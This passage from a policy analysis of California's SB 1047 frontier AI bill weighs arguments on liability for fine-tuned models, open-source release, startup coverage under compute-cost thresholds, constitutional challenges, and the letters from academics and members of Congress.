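| Same as for the original training | 4 × 10^24 operations; original company responsible | 1.2 × 10^25 operations; original company responsible |
| One-third of that price | 1.2 × 10^25 operations; original company responsible | 3.6 × 10^25 operations; the second firm responsible |

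At the original price, neither firm crosses the operations threshold, so the company that published the model has to account for both versions. If the price has fallen by two-thirds, the second firm crosses both thresholds. It becomes the developer of a new covered model and has to write its own protocol, test the model and hire an auditor.

A drafting mistake left a gap in the bill for cheaply fine-tuned copies, such as the $4 million version. Read literally, the bill would have given the original company less responsibility for the cheaper version than for the more expensive one, which nobody can have intended. The mistake would probably not have helped the company much, because a copy combined with other software was a derivative regardless of the cost of fine-tuning, and most firms build models into products. The company also had to test for the effects of later modifications in any case.

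A company responsible for a version would have been liable for harm it caused only if the attorney general proved that the company had broken one of its duties, for instance by failing to take reasonable care over safeguards. If the company had hired experts to fine-tune the model for attacks on power grids, and they had found that it gave no more help than public sources, the company would have had a good defense even though the attacks happened. If the tests had instead shown that a few million dollars of fine-tuning would produce a capable attack tool, and the company had published the model anyway, it would probably have been liable for both versions.

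The company's conduct also had to be a cause of the harm. According to the supporters' guide, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have "just caused the harm anyway". If the attacker had an equally capable model from another developer, the company might have escaped liability. The bill's final text excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm.

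Gandhi slightly oversimplified in writing that responsibility rested on the fine-tuner "and not on the original developer". The original developer's protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create "another covered model" that enabled a critical harm. Even when the fine-tuner took over the duties for its own version, the original developer could have faced questions about whether it should have published the original model.

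The company could not have protected itself through its license either. Open-source licenses commonly disclaim liability for what users do with the software, but the final bill would have voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation, or shifted it to someone else, in exchange for access to the model. The bill imposed no duties on the first firm, but it left other laws in place, so victims could still have sued that firm for negligence.

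### The risk that survived the amendments

The best argument that the bill would harm open-source AI still applied after the August amendments. The bill's definition of a post-training modification included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". Before releasing a model, a developer would therefore have had to consider what the model could do after someone removed its safeguards.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users and repair safeguards that fail, but it can do none of this for copies of a model it has published, and it cannot recall them. Brookings reported in 2024 that committed individuals could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Researchers were still removing them with little effort in 2025, although some had made removal harder by keeping dangerous material out of the training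 data.

A court might therefore have found it careless to publish a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards, however good those safeguards were at release. The bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These rules applied to both open and closed models, but developers of open models had fewer ways to satisfy them.

One factor in judging reasonable care might have made this worse, because courts were to compare a developer's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If most of those developers kept their models closed, their protocols would have included monitoring and shutdown, and an open developer's protocol would have looked weaker.

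The effect of this would have depended on the model. A developer that removed its model's safeguards for testing and still found no serious danger could have published it with little to fear. The bill was intended to prevent the release of a model found capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, and would have done so. The main burden would have fallen on models whose tests were inconclusive. A company could release a closed model cautiously and withdraw it if something went wrong, but it could not withdraw an open one, so its lawyers would often have advised against publishing.

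Supporters replied that developers already ran this risk. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the state's Civil Code generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Wiener told Y Combinator and a16z that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer, whereas SB 1047 let only the attorney general sue. Brookings accepted that the bill might make open release harder, but only to the extent that existing law did not already impose a similar standard.

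a16z disputed this. It argued that contracts between developers and users govern most software, and that courts "in deference to a contract" often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. This was a poor answer for most of the harms in the bill. People killed by a biological weapon would have signed no contract with the developer, and their families' losses would not be purely financial. a16z's point has more force for a cyberattack that destroys nothing physical but costs a developer's own customers a great deal of money.

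The supporters' reply was sound about compensation but left out several things the bill added. Negligence law generally makes a careless company pay after someone has been harmed. SB 1047 also prohibited the release itself, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce that before any harm occurred. The bill added civil penalties on top of damages and explicitly covered derivatives. In an ordinary lawsuit, the developer of an open model could argue that a criminal who removed the safeguards was the real cause of the harm. That argument would have been harder to make under SB 1047, which required developers to plan for such people.

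Wiener also described the bill as narrower than it was. On July 1 he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer failed in its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". The text then in print also allowed suits over an imminent threat to public safety, and it allowed civil penalties before any harm.

SB 1047 would probably have made companies somewhat more reluctant to publish their largest models. The effect would have been much smaller than that of a ban, and would have depended on how dangerous those models turned out to be.

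### Mozilla's case

Mozilla made the most careful case for open-source developers in an August 8 letter to Wiener, written with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing them. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) argued that open models lower costs for startups and academics and are easier for outside researchers and regulators to test. They also praised CalCompute and thanked Wiener's staff for listening.

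They objected mainly that the bill put too much responsibility on the original developer. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot provide assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. A developer that tried to control how people used an open model would also have to intrude on their privacy. They thought the law should divide responsibility among everyone involved in building and using a model, according to what each could do.

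The comparison is useful on the question of control but weak on danger, because a word processor gives a kidnapper almost no help beyond what a pencil would. The bill covered only catastrophes, and it excluded harm from information that was easily available elsewhere. As it stood on August 8, it required "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk, and no version required assurance that nobody would misuse a model.

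Unlike most opponents, the three organizations asked for specific changes:

- a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", which the bill explained only by saying what it did not mean;
- a second look at the requirement to identify tests that would be "sufficient" to provide that assurance, especially for modified versions;
- firmer rules for how the Frontier Model Division would update the thresholds;
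- a broader definition of an open-source model, to include models released with some legal or technical restrictions.

Wiener's amendments a week later partly met the first two requests. They replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, a standard courts have long used. Instead of identifying tests "sufficient" to provide assurance, developers had to take reasonable care in evaluating the risk. The amendments also removed the definition of an open-source model. This probably did little harm to open developers, because in the June text the definition mattered mainly for an advisory committee.

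Mozilla still opposed the bill and had been making its case in publications such as The Hill and the San Francisco Examiner (Mozilla, 2024). After the final vote, it asked Newsom to consider the "serious harm" the bill might do and to pursue alternatives. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) welcomed "many of the positive changes" but objected, for example, that the new Board of Frontier Models would oversee the computing thresholds "without statutory requirements for updating thresholds as AI proves safe".

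This was a poor example. The bill required the Government Operations Agency to update the thresholds every year, with the board's approval, and to keep them aimed at models posing a "significant risk" of critical harm. Mozilla was right that nothing expressly required the agency to raise a threshold when large models proved harmless. But an agency that kept regulating models it knew to be harmless would have been ignoring that requirement.

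After the veto, Surman, Mozilla's president, returned to the stronger argument, telling Roll Call that the bill made anyone who created something responsible for "the whole chain of innovation". He compared this to telling people never to produce raw materials that someone might turn into something dangerous. The bill required courts to consider the quality of a developer's testing, so a developer that had tested its model properly would have had a strong, though not guaranteed, defense against liability for someone else's changes. A small nonprofit might still reasonably worry about paying for the lawsuit, but it would have faced that problem as a developer only if it could afford to train a covered model or fine-tune one on a very large scale.

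Mozilla's arguments also reached Congress. The three organizations had written that some outcomes were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify" and had warned about users' privacy. A week later, eight House Democrats from California told Newsom that it was "difficult if impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including privacy. The members or their staff had probably copied the wording and left out the word "not".

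### The advisory committee and models from other states

The June text set up an advisory committee on open-source AI. Wiener presented it as a benefit, writing that it would "advocate for and support" safe open-source development. a16z saw it as a threat, arguing that the committee could only add to the rules that already applied to everyone. It also argued that courts often treat official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable, even when they are not binding, so an open-source developer that obeyed the law but ignored the guidelines might still end up in court.

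Both sides exaggerated. The committee was to write testing guidelines for open models that could not cause critical harms, advise the legislature on incentives such as tax credits, and advise the Frontier Model Division on future policy. None of these tasks amounted to advocacy, and a16z was right that any tax credit would have needed a separate law. But because the guidelines were for models that could not cause critical harms, they were an unlikely basis for a lawsuit about a catastrophe.

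a16z was also wrong that the bill contained no specific protections for open-source models. A developer did not have to be able to shut down derivatives it did not control, and the June text reserved one of the supervising board's five seats for a member of the open-source community. The final bill kept that seat on a board of nine. The supporters' guide to the final bill does not mention the advisory committee, so Wiener had probably dropped it by then.

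The House Democrats also argued that a company could release an open model in another state and Californians could still download it. This fit their broader complaint that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit". Gandhi replied that a company could not avoid the bill by moving its headquarters, because it would apply to every company doing business in California. That was a good answer in the case of the large American developers. Meta, which published the best-known open models, had its headquarters in the state and could hardly have stopped doing business there.

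The bill's text was less clear than Gandhi suggested. As a16z pointed out, it did not mention doing business in California. It defined a developer as anyone who trained a covered model, wherever they were. a16z added that courts presume a state's laws do not apply outside its borders, so a judge would probably have required some connection with California and might well have chosen the one Gandhi and Wiener described.

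That would have left out a foreign laboratory with no customers or staff in the state. California would have had little power to stop such a laboratory from publishing a dangerous model online. The members of Congress were right about this kind of developer, though any state's law on open models would have the same gap. A federal law would also struggle to reach a company that operated entirely abroad.

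## The claims about startups, proof of safety and companies leaving California

On July 1, Wiener told Y Combinator and a16z that the bill did not cover startups, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. a16z replied on August 2 that the bill covered some startups already and would soon cover many more.

### Would the bill have covered startups?

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless". It wrote that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than that on training, and that several of its portfolio companies had raised well over $100 million to do so.

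This confuses the money a company raises with the cost of one model. The bill counted only the computing power used to train a particular model, at the market price of cloud computing. It did not count salaries or data, and it probably did not count experiments done while developing the model.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on such computing over about a year. The paper estimates that all of MiniMax's final runs together cost about $32 million and all of Z.ai's about $27 million, so neither company had a model near the bill's threshold.

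Some startups do train at that scale, though. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Less than two years later it released Grok-3, the first model known to have used more than 10^26 operations, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Wiener's statement that startups weren't covered was too strong, because the bill exempted cheap models, not new or small companies.

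When a16z wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", it had found a real gap, because the text at the time set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations with no minimum cost. Brookings unfairly listed this claim among the misrepresentations of the bill. From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the operations threshold for fine-tuning, and no dollar threshold would have protected small companies if it had. Wiener's August amendments closed the gap by adding the $10 million condition.

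a16z's broader claim, that the law would reach anyone who modified a covered model, was wrong because the safety duties fell on a "developer". The June text from the California Legislature defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model, or who fine-tuned one using enough computing power. The law firm Orrick (2024) read the definition the same way in July. A startup that adapted someone else's model for customer service would not have been a developer.

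The final text, which the AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), did put some duties on other businesses. Contractors working for a covered developer could not punish whistleblowers. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify certain customers, with penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation. But a cluster that large needs about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so very few startups could have owned one.

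Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, made a better objection. He told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models. The bill's definition of a "person" included any nongovernmental "group of persons acting in concert", so a coalition could have counted as a developer. A coalition using donated supercomputer time could have crossed the $100 million threshold without spending that much, because the bill valued computing at market prices. Government bodies were probably exempt.

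### What it costs to reach the thresholds

a16z also argued that progress in computing would soon bring in "a large number of startups". It compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s on "supercomputers", whose limits a modern smartphone would exceed.

The comparison fits the version of the bill that the Senate passed in May, which had no dollar threshold, but not the version a16z was writing about. In that later version, a new model had to exceed both a computing threshold and a $100 million cost threshold to be covered. As computing became cheaper, $100 million would buy more operations, so the smallest covered model would become larger.

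Denain and Wu estimate the cost of training a model by dividing the number of operations by the number a chip completes in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rental price. The chip in their calculation has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, but companies typically achieve only 15 to 35 percent of that in the main stage of training. At 35 percent, 10^26 operations take about 80 million chip-hours. The table applies this method to the bill's thresholds and to two later models, using Denain and Wu's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Less efficient training would cost more.

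| Training run | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations | 24 million | $36–72 million |
| Main threshold, 10^26 operations | 80 million | $120–240 million |
| Main threshold, with lower-precision arithmetic | 52 million | $79–157 million |
| Claude Opus 4, about 1.5 × 10^26 operations | 120 million | $180–360 million |
| Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 operations | 400 million | $600 million–$1.2 billion |

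Epoch AI uses the same range of rental prices for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024. At those prices, almost any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 would have cost more than $100 million to train, so the dollar threshold would have made little difference at first.

The bill's cost threshold would matter more now. Some companies train with lower-precision arithmetic, which rounds numbers more coarsely so that a chip can do more operations per second. At the low end of the price range, this reduces the cost of 10^26 operations to about $79 million, and the bill would not have covered a model trained at that price. Newer chips probably lower the cost further.

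The effect would have grown over time. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $160 million in 2024 and the price halved every two years. The same run would cost $40 million in 2028, and a developer would need 2.5 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million threshold, ignoring inflation. a16z cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost, as a reason the bill would reach startups. But because the threshold was in dollars, Moore's Law would have made it easier for startups to stay below it.

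a16z's count of covered models was also wrong. It said that at least three models already exceeded "this threshold": Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. But it was using the threshold for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, so the relevant figure was 10^26, which no known model had reached. a16z predicted that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year", but the number was zero.

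Higher spending was a more likely reason for the bill's coverage to widen. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds from Epoch AI's data to July 2026 that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those models would cost too little for SB 1047 to cover them. The bill would have covered a startup that wanted to compete with the largest models, but that startup would have been spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

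Today the thresholds would almost certainly cover xAI, whose Grok 4 had the largest known training run in a summary by Epoch AI. They would very probably cover OpenAI too, since even the low estimates for GPT-4.5's chips, training time and rental price imply a cost of about $130 million. They would likely also cover Anthropic, although Epoch AI treats its figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. Developers rarely publish these numbers, and newer models are not always larger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less computing power than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

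Google and Meta probably belong on the list as well. Brookings estimates in a guide to SB 53, the 2025 law with the same operations threshold, that five to eight companies fall under it, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The guide wrongly states that no model has reached 10^26 operations, and SB 53 also has a revenue test, but a similar number is plausible for SB 1047. JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, a legal overview for developers, predicted that a "significant number of companies" would qualify. That seems too high unless the prediction was for several years ahead.

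### Did developers have to prove that a model was safe?

Chamber of Progress claimed the bill forced developers to "imagine every conceivable negative outcome" of anyone using their tool. NVCA said developers would have to certify that a model was "entirely free of potential hazards", even if someone removed all its protections.

Both groups quoted the test for the limited duty exemption, which was optional. A developer that could not meet the test could still train its model, but had to write a protocol and take the other precautions. CalChamber made the same mistake when it said that the exemption "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether".

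The June 20 text, which dropped the exemption, required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against producing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. A developer could therefore release a model with some risk of catastrophe, as long as the risk was not unreasonable. The text also stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. No version of the bill required developers to prove that a model could never cause a catastrophe, although some opponents said the bill did.

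a16z had a more modest complaint, that the bill said what reasonable assurance was not but never what it was. This was fair, and it mattered because the phrase could demand more than ordinary carefulness. Suppose a developer runs every test known to the field and finds nothing alarming, but its own researchers think the tests miss a great deal. A court applying reasonable assurance might decide that the developer did not have good enough grounds for confidence. A court applying reasonable care would ask what a careful developer would have done, and might decide that this one had done enough.

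The August amendments changed the bill's standard to reasonable care. Brookings thought the change would probably make safety practices less rigorous but the law more predictable, since courts have applied reasonable care for centuries. It also suspected that the old standard was dropped partly because opponents had misread it.

The final bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was still stricter than a duty of care, because it did not mention care. A developer that did everything properly but misjudged the danger could in principle have violated it. A court would probably have been reluctant to punish such a developer, but the wording did not rule it out.

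The opponents' best point was that there were no agreed tests for AI safety. a16z wrote that the field lacked "standardized metrics and benchmarks", which would make audits difficult for auditors and companies. Brookings, which generally defended the bill, acknowledged that a frontier model's capabilities are hard to uncover fully and that good methods were still developing. Goldman reports that in June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought regulation of this kind was premature until the industry had agreed on a policy for scaling up models responsibly.

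Wiener answered that the large laboratories had already promised to test their models. That showed they had tests to run, but it did not settle what result would be safe enough. The final bill dealt with this partly by requiring courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers, and partly by requiring the Government Operations Agency to publish guidance. The agency had until January 1, 2027, to issue the guidance and its rules for auditors. Compulsory audits were to begin a year earlier, so the first auditors might have had to work without state rules.

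a16z also objected to the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, because words such as "outputs" and "influence" might take in ordinary software. Y Combinator had said the same about Google's search algorithm. The definition was broad, but a program also had to exceed the thresholds for operations and cost, which excluded almost all software.

### How much liability the bill added

Wiener told the two firms that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". a16z replied that the bill created new liability. Both statements were true, because the bill could create new liability that was narrower than the liability under existing law.

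| | Existing injury law | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone harmed | The attorney general |
| Which developers | Any | Those with covered models |
| When | Usually after harm | After a violation, though civil penalties require harm or an imminent threat |
| What the court can order | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | The same, plus civil penalties and orders to comply |
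| Specific duties | Few | Protocol, tests, audits, reports |

The bill would have added a narrow liability to the broad one developers already faced, because it stated that its duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws. Wiener wrote as if only one of the two would apply. The bill could also have helped private plaintiffs indirectly, because section 669 of California's Evidence Code lets a court presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent.

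The bill also applied earlier than most liability law. a16z pointed out that even strict product liability begins only when a company sells or distributes a defective product, whereas SB 1047 imposed duties before training started. A company that never released its model would still have needed a protocol. The bill deliberately covered unreleased models because a thief could steal one, or it might cause harm during testing.

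The penalties were large but probably not ruinous for a company able to train a covered model. The June text based them on the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. By the time a16z wrote in August, the bill based them on the cost of the computing power used to train it. Under the June wording, a company that divided its spending as OpenAI did in 2024 might have faced penalties ten times higher if a court had counted experiments as part of development. NVCA still quoted the June formula on August 6.

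Damages could have been far larger than the civil penalties, because a developer found responsible for a cyberattack that cost $500 million could have owed the full amount. The penalties would therefore have mattered most when a company put the public in imminent danger but nobody was hurt.

a16z was more concerned about court orders. It warned that startups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the attorney general "orders the developer to shut down". The attorney general could only ask for this, and a judge would have decided. Still, the risk to a startup's business was real, and it was one of the few ways in which the bill could have affected companies with no duties under it. Brookings wrote that after the August amendments the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. That limit applied to civil penalties, and the final text put no such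 condition on court orders.

a16z also complained that competitors could use public records requests to obtain a developer's confidential reports. The final text exempted both protocols and audit reports from California's public records law.

### Would companies have left California?

Y Combinator's June letter claimed that companies outside the state would be free of the bill's burden, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work".

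As a16z pointed out, the bill contained no such rule, and the final text did not add one. The state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, does have such a rule, because it defines a covered business as one that "does business in the State of California". Wiener could have settled the argument by copying that phrase into SB 1047.

The omission would not have let companies escape the bill simply by moving. a16z cited *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation* (2020) for the presumption that state laws stop at the border. In that case, a California court refused to apply the state's labor law to a nonresident's work elsewhere. But a company can act in California without being based there. Suppose a developer moves from San Francisco to Austin, trains its models in Texas, and keeps selling access to Californians. Those sales take place at least partly in California, so the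 ban on releasing dangerous models would very probably still apply. It is less clear that California could have required a protocol before a training run in Texas.

Such a company might have avoided some of the bill by moving, but to be confident of avoiding all of it, it would have had to give up its California customers. Wiener thought no large laboratory would abandon what he called the fifth-largest economy in the world. a16z pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently said they would withhold some AI products from the European Union, a much larger market, because of its regulations. This is decent evidence that companies sometimes withhold products, but withholding a product is different from moving a company. If OpenAI or Anthropic had withheld products from California, they would also have cut off customers in San Francisco, their home city.

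The rest of a16z's evidence was weaker. The firm noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs. It also listed companies that had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere, including Tesla, Apple and HP. None of this was about AI developers, and much of it had little to do with regulation. According to the headline of the article a16z cited for the HP example, the company moved to save costs and recruit talent.

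NVCA's prediction that small teams would leave was also weak, because the bill's requirements would have applied to almost none of them. By NVCA's count, California's AI startups raised $31 billion in 2024, much of it while the bill was advancing through the legislature.

Founders might still have left because they believed the bill covered them, or because they expected worse laws to follow. A state's reputation does affect where people start companies. But if founders had left for those reasons, some of the blame would have belonged to the firms that had told startups they were covered. The narrower law that California passed in 2025 offered a partial test of the prediction that companies would leave.

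### The constitutional argument

a16z claimed that the bill violated the U.S. Constitution. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and the Supreme Court has long held that this also limits what states can do on their own, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

The main case a16z cited is *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its fruit in Arizona instead of at its existing plant just across the border in California. Complying would have cost about $200,000, and the state's main interest was having Arizona's name on good melons. The Court ruled against Arizona, saying that a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

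a16z described the test as whether the burden is "in excess of" the benefits, leaving out the word "clearly". The omission made the bill look easier to challenge than it was, because under the actual test a state can win even if the costs of its law are somewhat greater than the benefits.

The second case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), was about a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. a16z cited the case because a majority of the justices said that courts could still weigh burdens against benefits as in *Pike*. That was accurate, but a16z did not mention that California won. The Court also rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control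 business in other states.

That result would have made a challenge to SB 1047 difficult. The bill treated all developers alike, and many of the companies most likely to bear its costs were in California. a16z argued that the local benefits were "essentially nil" because federal law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks. But those laws punish attackers, while the bill was meant to stop developers from supplying them with dangerous tools. Few judges would say that preventing mass casualties has no value. Challengers would have had a better chance arguing that the bill would not prevent them, because a model released elsewhere could still harm Californians.

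a16z also weakened its own case. It argued that the bill placed "tremendous" burdens on interstate commerce, but also that developers could avoid those burdens by leaving California. A lawyer may make both arguments in the alternative, but the more easily a company could escape the bill by moving, the less the bill would have burdened business in other states.

Chamber of Progress separately argued that code is speech and that the bill was a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication. It relied on *Reno v. ACLU*, which was about indecent material on the internet, and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, which was about violent video games. Neither case decided whether an AI model's parameters are speech. The argument would have been strongest against the ban on releasing open-source models, because publishing a model's parameters resembles publishing a document.

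Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, thought the bill was open to "obvious constitutional challenges". Chamber of Progress also quoted Will Rinehart, a policy researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, who called it "probably illegal". Ramaswamy was writing for an opponent of the bill, and Rinehart studies the political economy of technology, so their opinions are limited evidence of how courts would have ruled. The Supreme Court's decisions suggest the interstate commerce argument would probably have failed, though a lawsuit could still have delayed enforcement.

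Even a successful challenge might not have defeated the whole bill. Under the final text, if a court struck down one provision, or one application of a provision, the rest would stay in force. A judge could therefore have stopped California from regulating a training run in Texas while leaving the bill in force for companies in San Francisco.

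## The academics and members of Congress who opposed the bill

In the spring and early summer of 2024, most of the bill's loudest critics worked for AI companies or invested in them. In August, a famous Stanford professor, groups of university researchers and nine Democratic members of Congress made many of the same arguments. These critics were harder to dismiss as self-interested.

### Fei-Fei Li's article

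Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute. Fortune listed her among the bill's critics in mid-July and published her reasons on August 6. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) called the bill "well-meaning" but predicted that it would damage AI research across the country.

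Li argued that developers would be liable for other people's misuse of their models and would become too cautious. She also said that the shutdown requirement would "devastate the open-source community", a claim that relied on a doubtful reading of the bill. She argued that academic research would suffer too, because universities depend on models that companies publish, and asked how computer science students could learn without them.

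Li conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. But she wanted the government to spend much more on university research, and said the bill would cover universities if that happened. Stanford, a private university, could have come under the bill by spending more than $100 million on computing power for one model. The University of California was less likely to, because the bill probably exempted government bodies. Li also wrongly described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million, when the bill had required both since June.

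Li's stronger argument was that the bill would harm academics indirectly, because they would lose tools they could not afford to build if companies stopped publishing their largest models. The loss would depend on how many models companies withheld because of the bill, which Li did not estimate.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied to Fei-Fei Li in an open letter. He wrote that the bill required developers to take reasonable safeguards against specific catastrophes, not to predict every use of a model. He also pointed out that Li said she favored AI legislation but suggested nothing concrete to prevent mass casualties or large cyberattacks. Marcus said he was sure she had written in good faith.

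Li had also founded an AI startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024). Lovely reported that a16z was one of its investors. Neither Li's article nor Fortune's accompanying note about her mentions World Labs or a16z.

Readers should have had this information, because much of the article's influence came from Li's standing as an independent academic. But the investment doesn't show that a16z prompted the article, and a Stanford professor could easily have arrived at her arguments about students and research budgets on her own. World Labs was also unlikely to fall under the bill soon, because a company that had raised $230 million in total would probably not have spent $100 million on computing power for one model.

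### Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and the university letters

Andrew Ng had warned about perjury, but his more basic objection was that the bill regulated AI technology instead of its applications. "There are sensible proposals for AI regulations," he told Fortune in July. "Unfortunately SB-1047 is not one of them." In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he said he would prefer a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, standard watermarks for AI-generated content and more investment in safety research.

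Regulating applications works well when a hospital or a bank uses AI, because a regulator can inspect those institutions. It does much less to stop a terrorist, who will ignore the rules. The bill's academic supporters later asked what the "application" would be in that case.

Ng also predicted that the Frontier Model Division's five-member board would be "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture", because the division could charge developers fees and change the fine-tuning threshold. The August amendments only partly dealt with this concern, because the new board still had a say in the thresholds.

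Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. He gave his affiliation as New York University, where he is a professor, and did not mention Meta, which had raised concerns about the bill.

Three Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, headed the letter's list of 228 signatures. But only about 20 signatories gave a university affiliation, and nine of those were professors. Most of the others were founders, executives, engineers and investors, including three from a16z or its cryptocurrency arm. At least four people appear on the list twice.

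Gonzalez added a comment that the bill would "kill open-source development", which he considered essential to AI safety research. William Wang, who holds a chair in AI at the University of California, Santa Barbara, commented that it would divert money from the university's core academic programs. He did not explain how, and the bill did not require the university to spend anything on its own teaching or research. He may have meant the CalCompute cluster, but work on that depended on separate funding from the legislature.

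Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven University of California campuses signed another statement. Postdocs and graduate students, but no faculty, from Stanford and the University of Southern California also signed. CalChamber publicized the statement on August 9 without saying how many people had signed it.

These researchers called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" and feared that companies would publish fewer open models. Their most serious objection was to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting", because the bill required developers to judge what a model could do before releasing it.

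### The researchers who supported the bill

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, supported the bill. So did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. The four wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders the day after Li's article appeared. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it did not set up a licensing system. On August 15, Bengio called the bill "technically sound" in an article for Fortune (2024).

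About 80 academics, roughly half of them doctoral students or postdocs, signed a longer letter that came out in early September. In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) responded to the claim that the science was too immature by pointing out that developers had already promised, at an AI summit in Seoul, to test their models and define which risks would be intolerable. They thought this testing should be mandatory.

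They also argued that the bill could work while the science was immature because it did not prescribe any particular test. They said "reasonable care" would demand more as methods improved, and the threat of liability would encourage companies to improve them. In a comment on the *Open Letter*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted that companies would instead copy each other's safety practices, because that was the safest way to avoid being sued, and would stop trying new ones.

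Both effects were plausible. The bill required courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers, which gave companies a reason to imitate each other. But it also required courts to consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, so a company could not safely have copied competitors' tests that it knew were poor.

More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported the bill. On September 9, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that they had signed a statement calling it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future, more powerful AI, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. Their support is good evidence that people who worked on these models considered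 the testing practical, but weaker evidence that the bill's penalties and deadlines were sensible.

### Zoe Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees AI research. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she said that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly.

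She argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", so no standard tests could confirm whether a model might cause a critical harm. She also said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties, whereas misinformation and discrimination were already hurting people.

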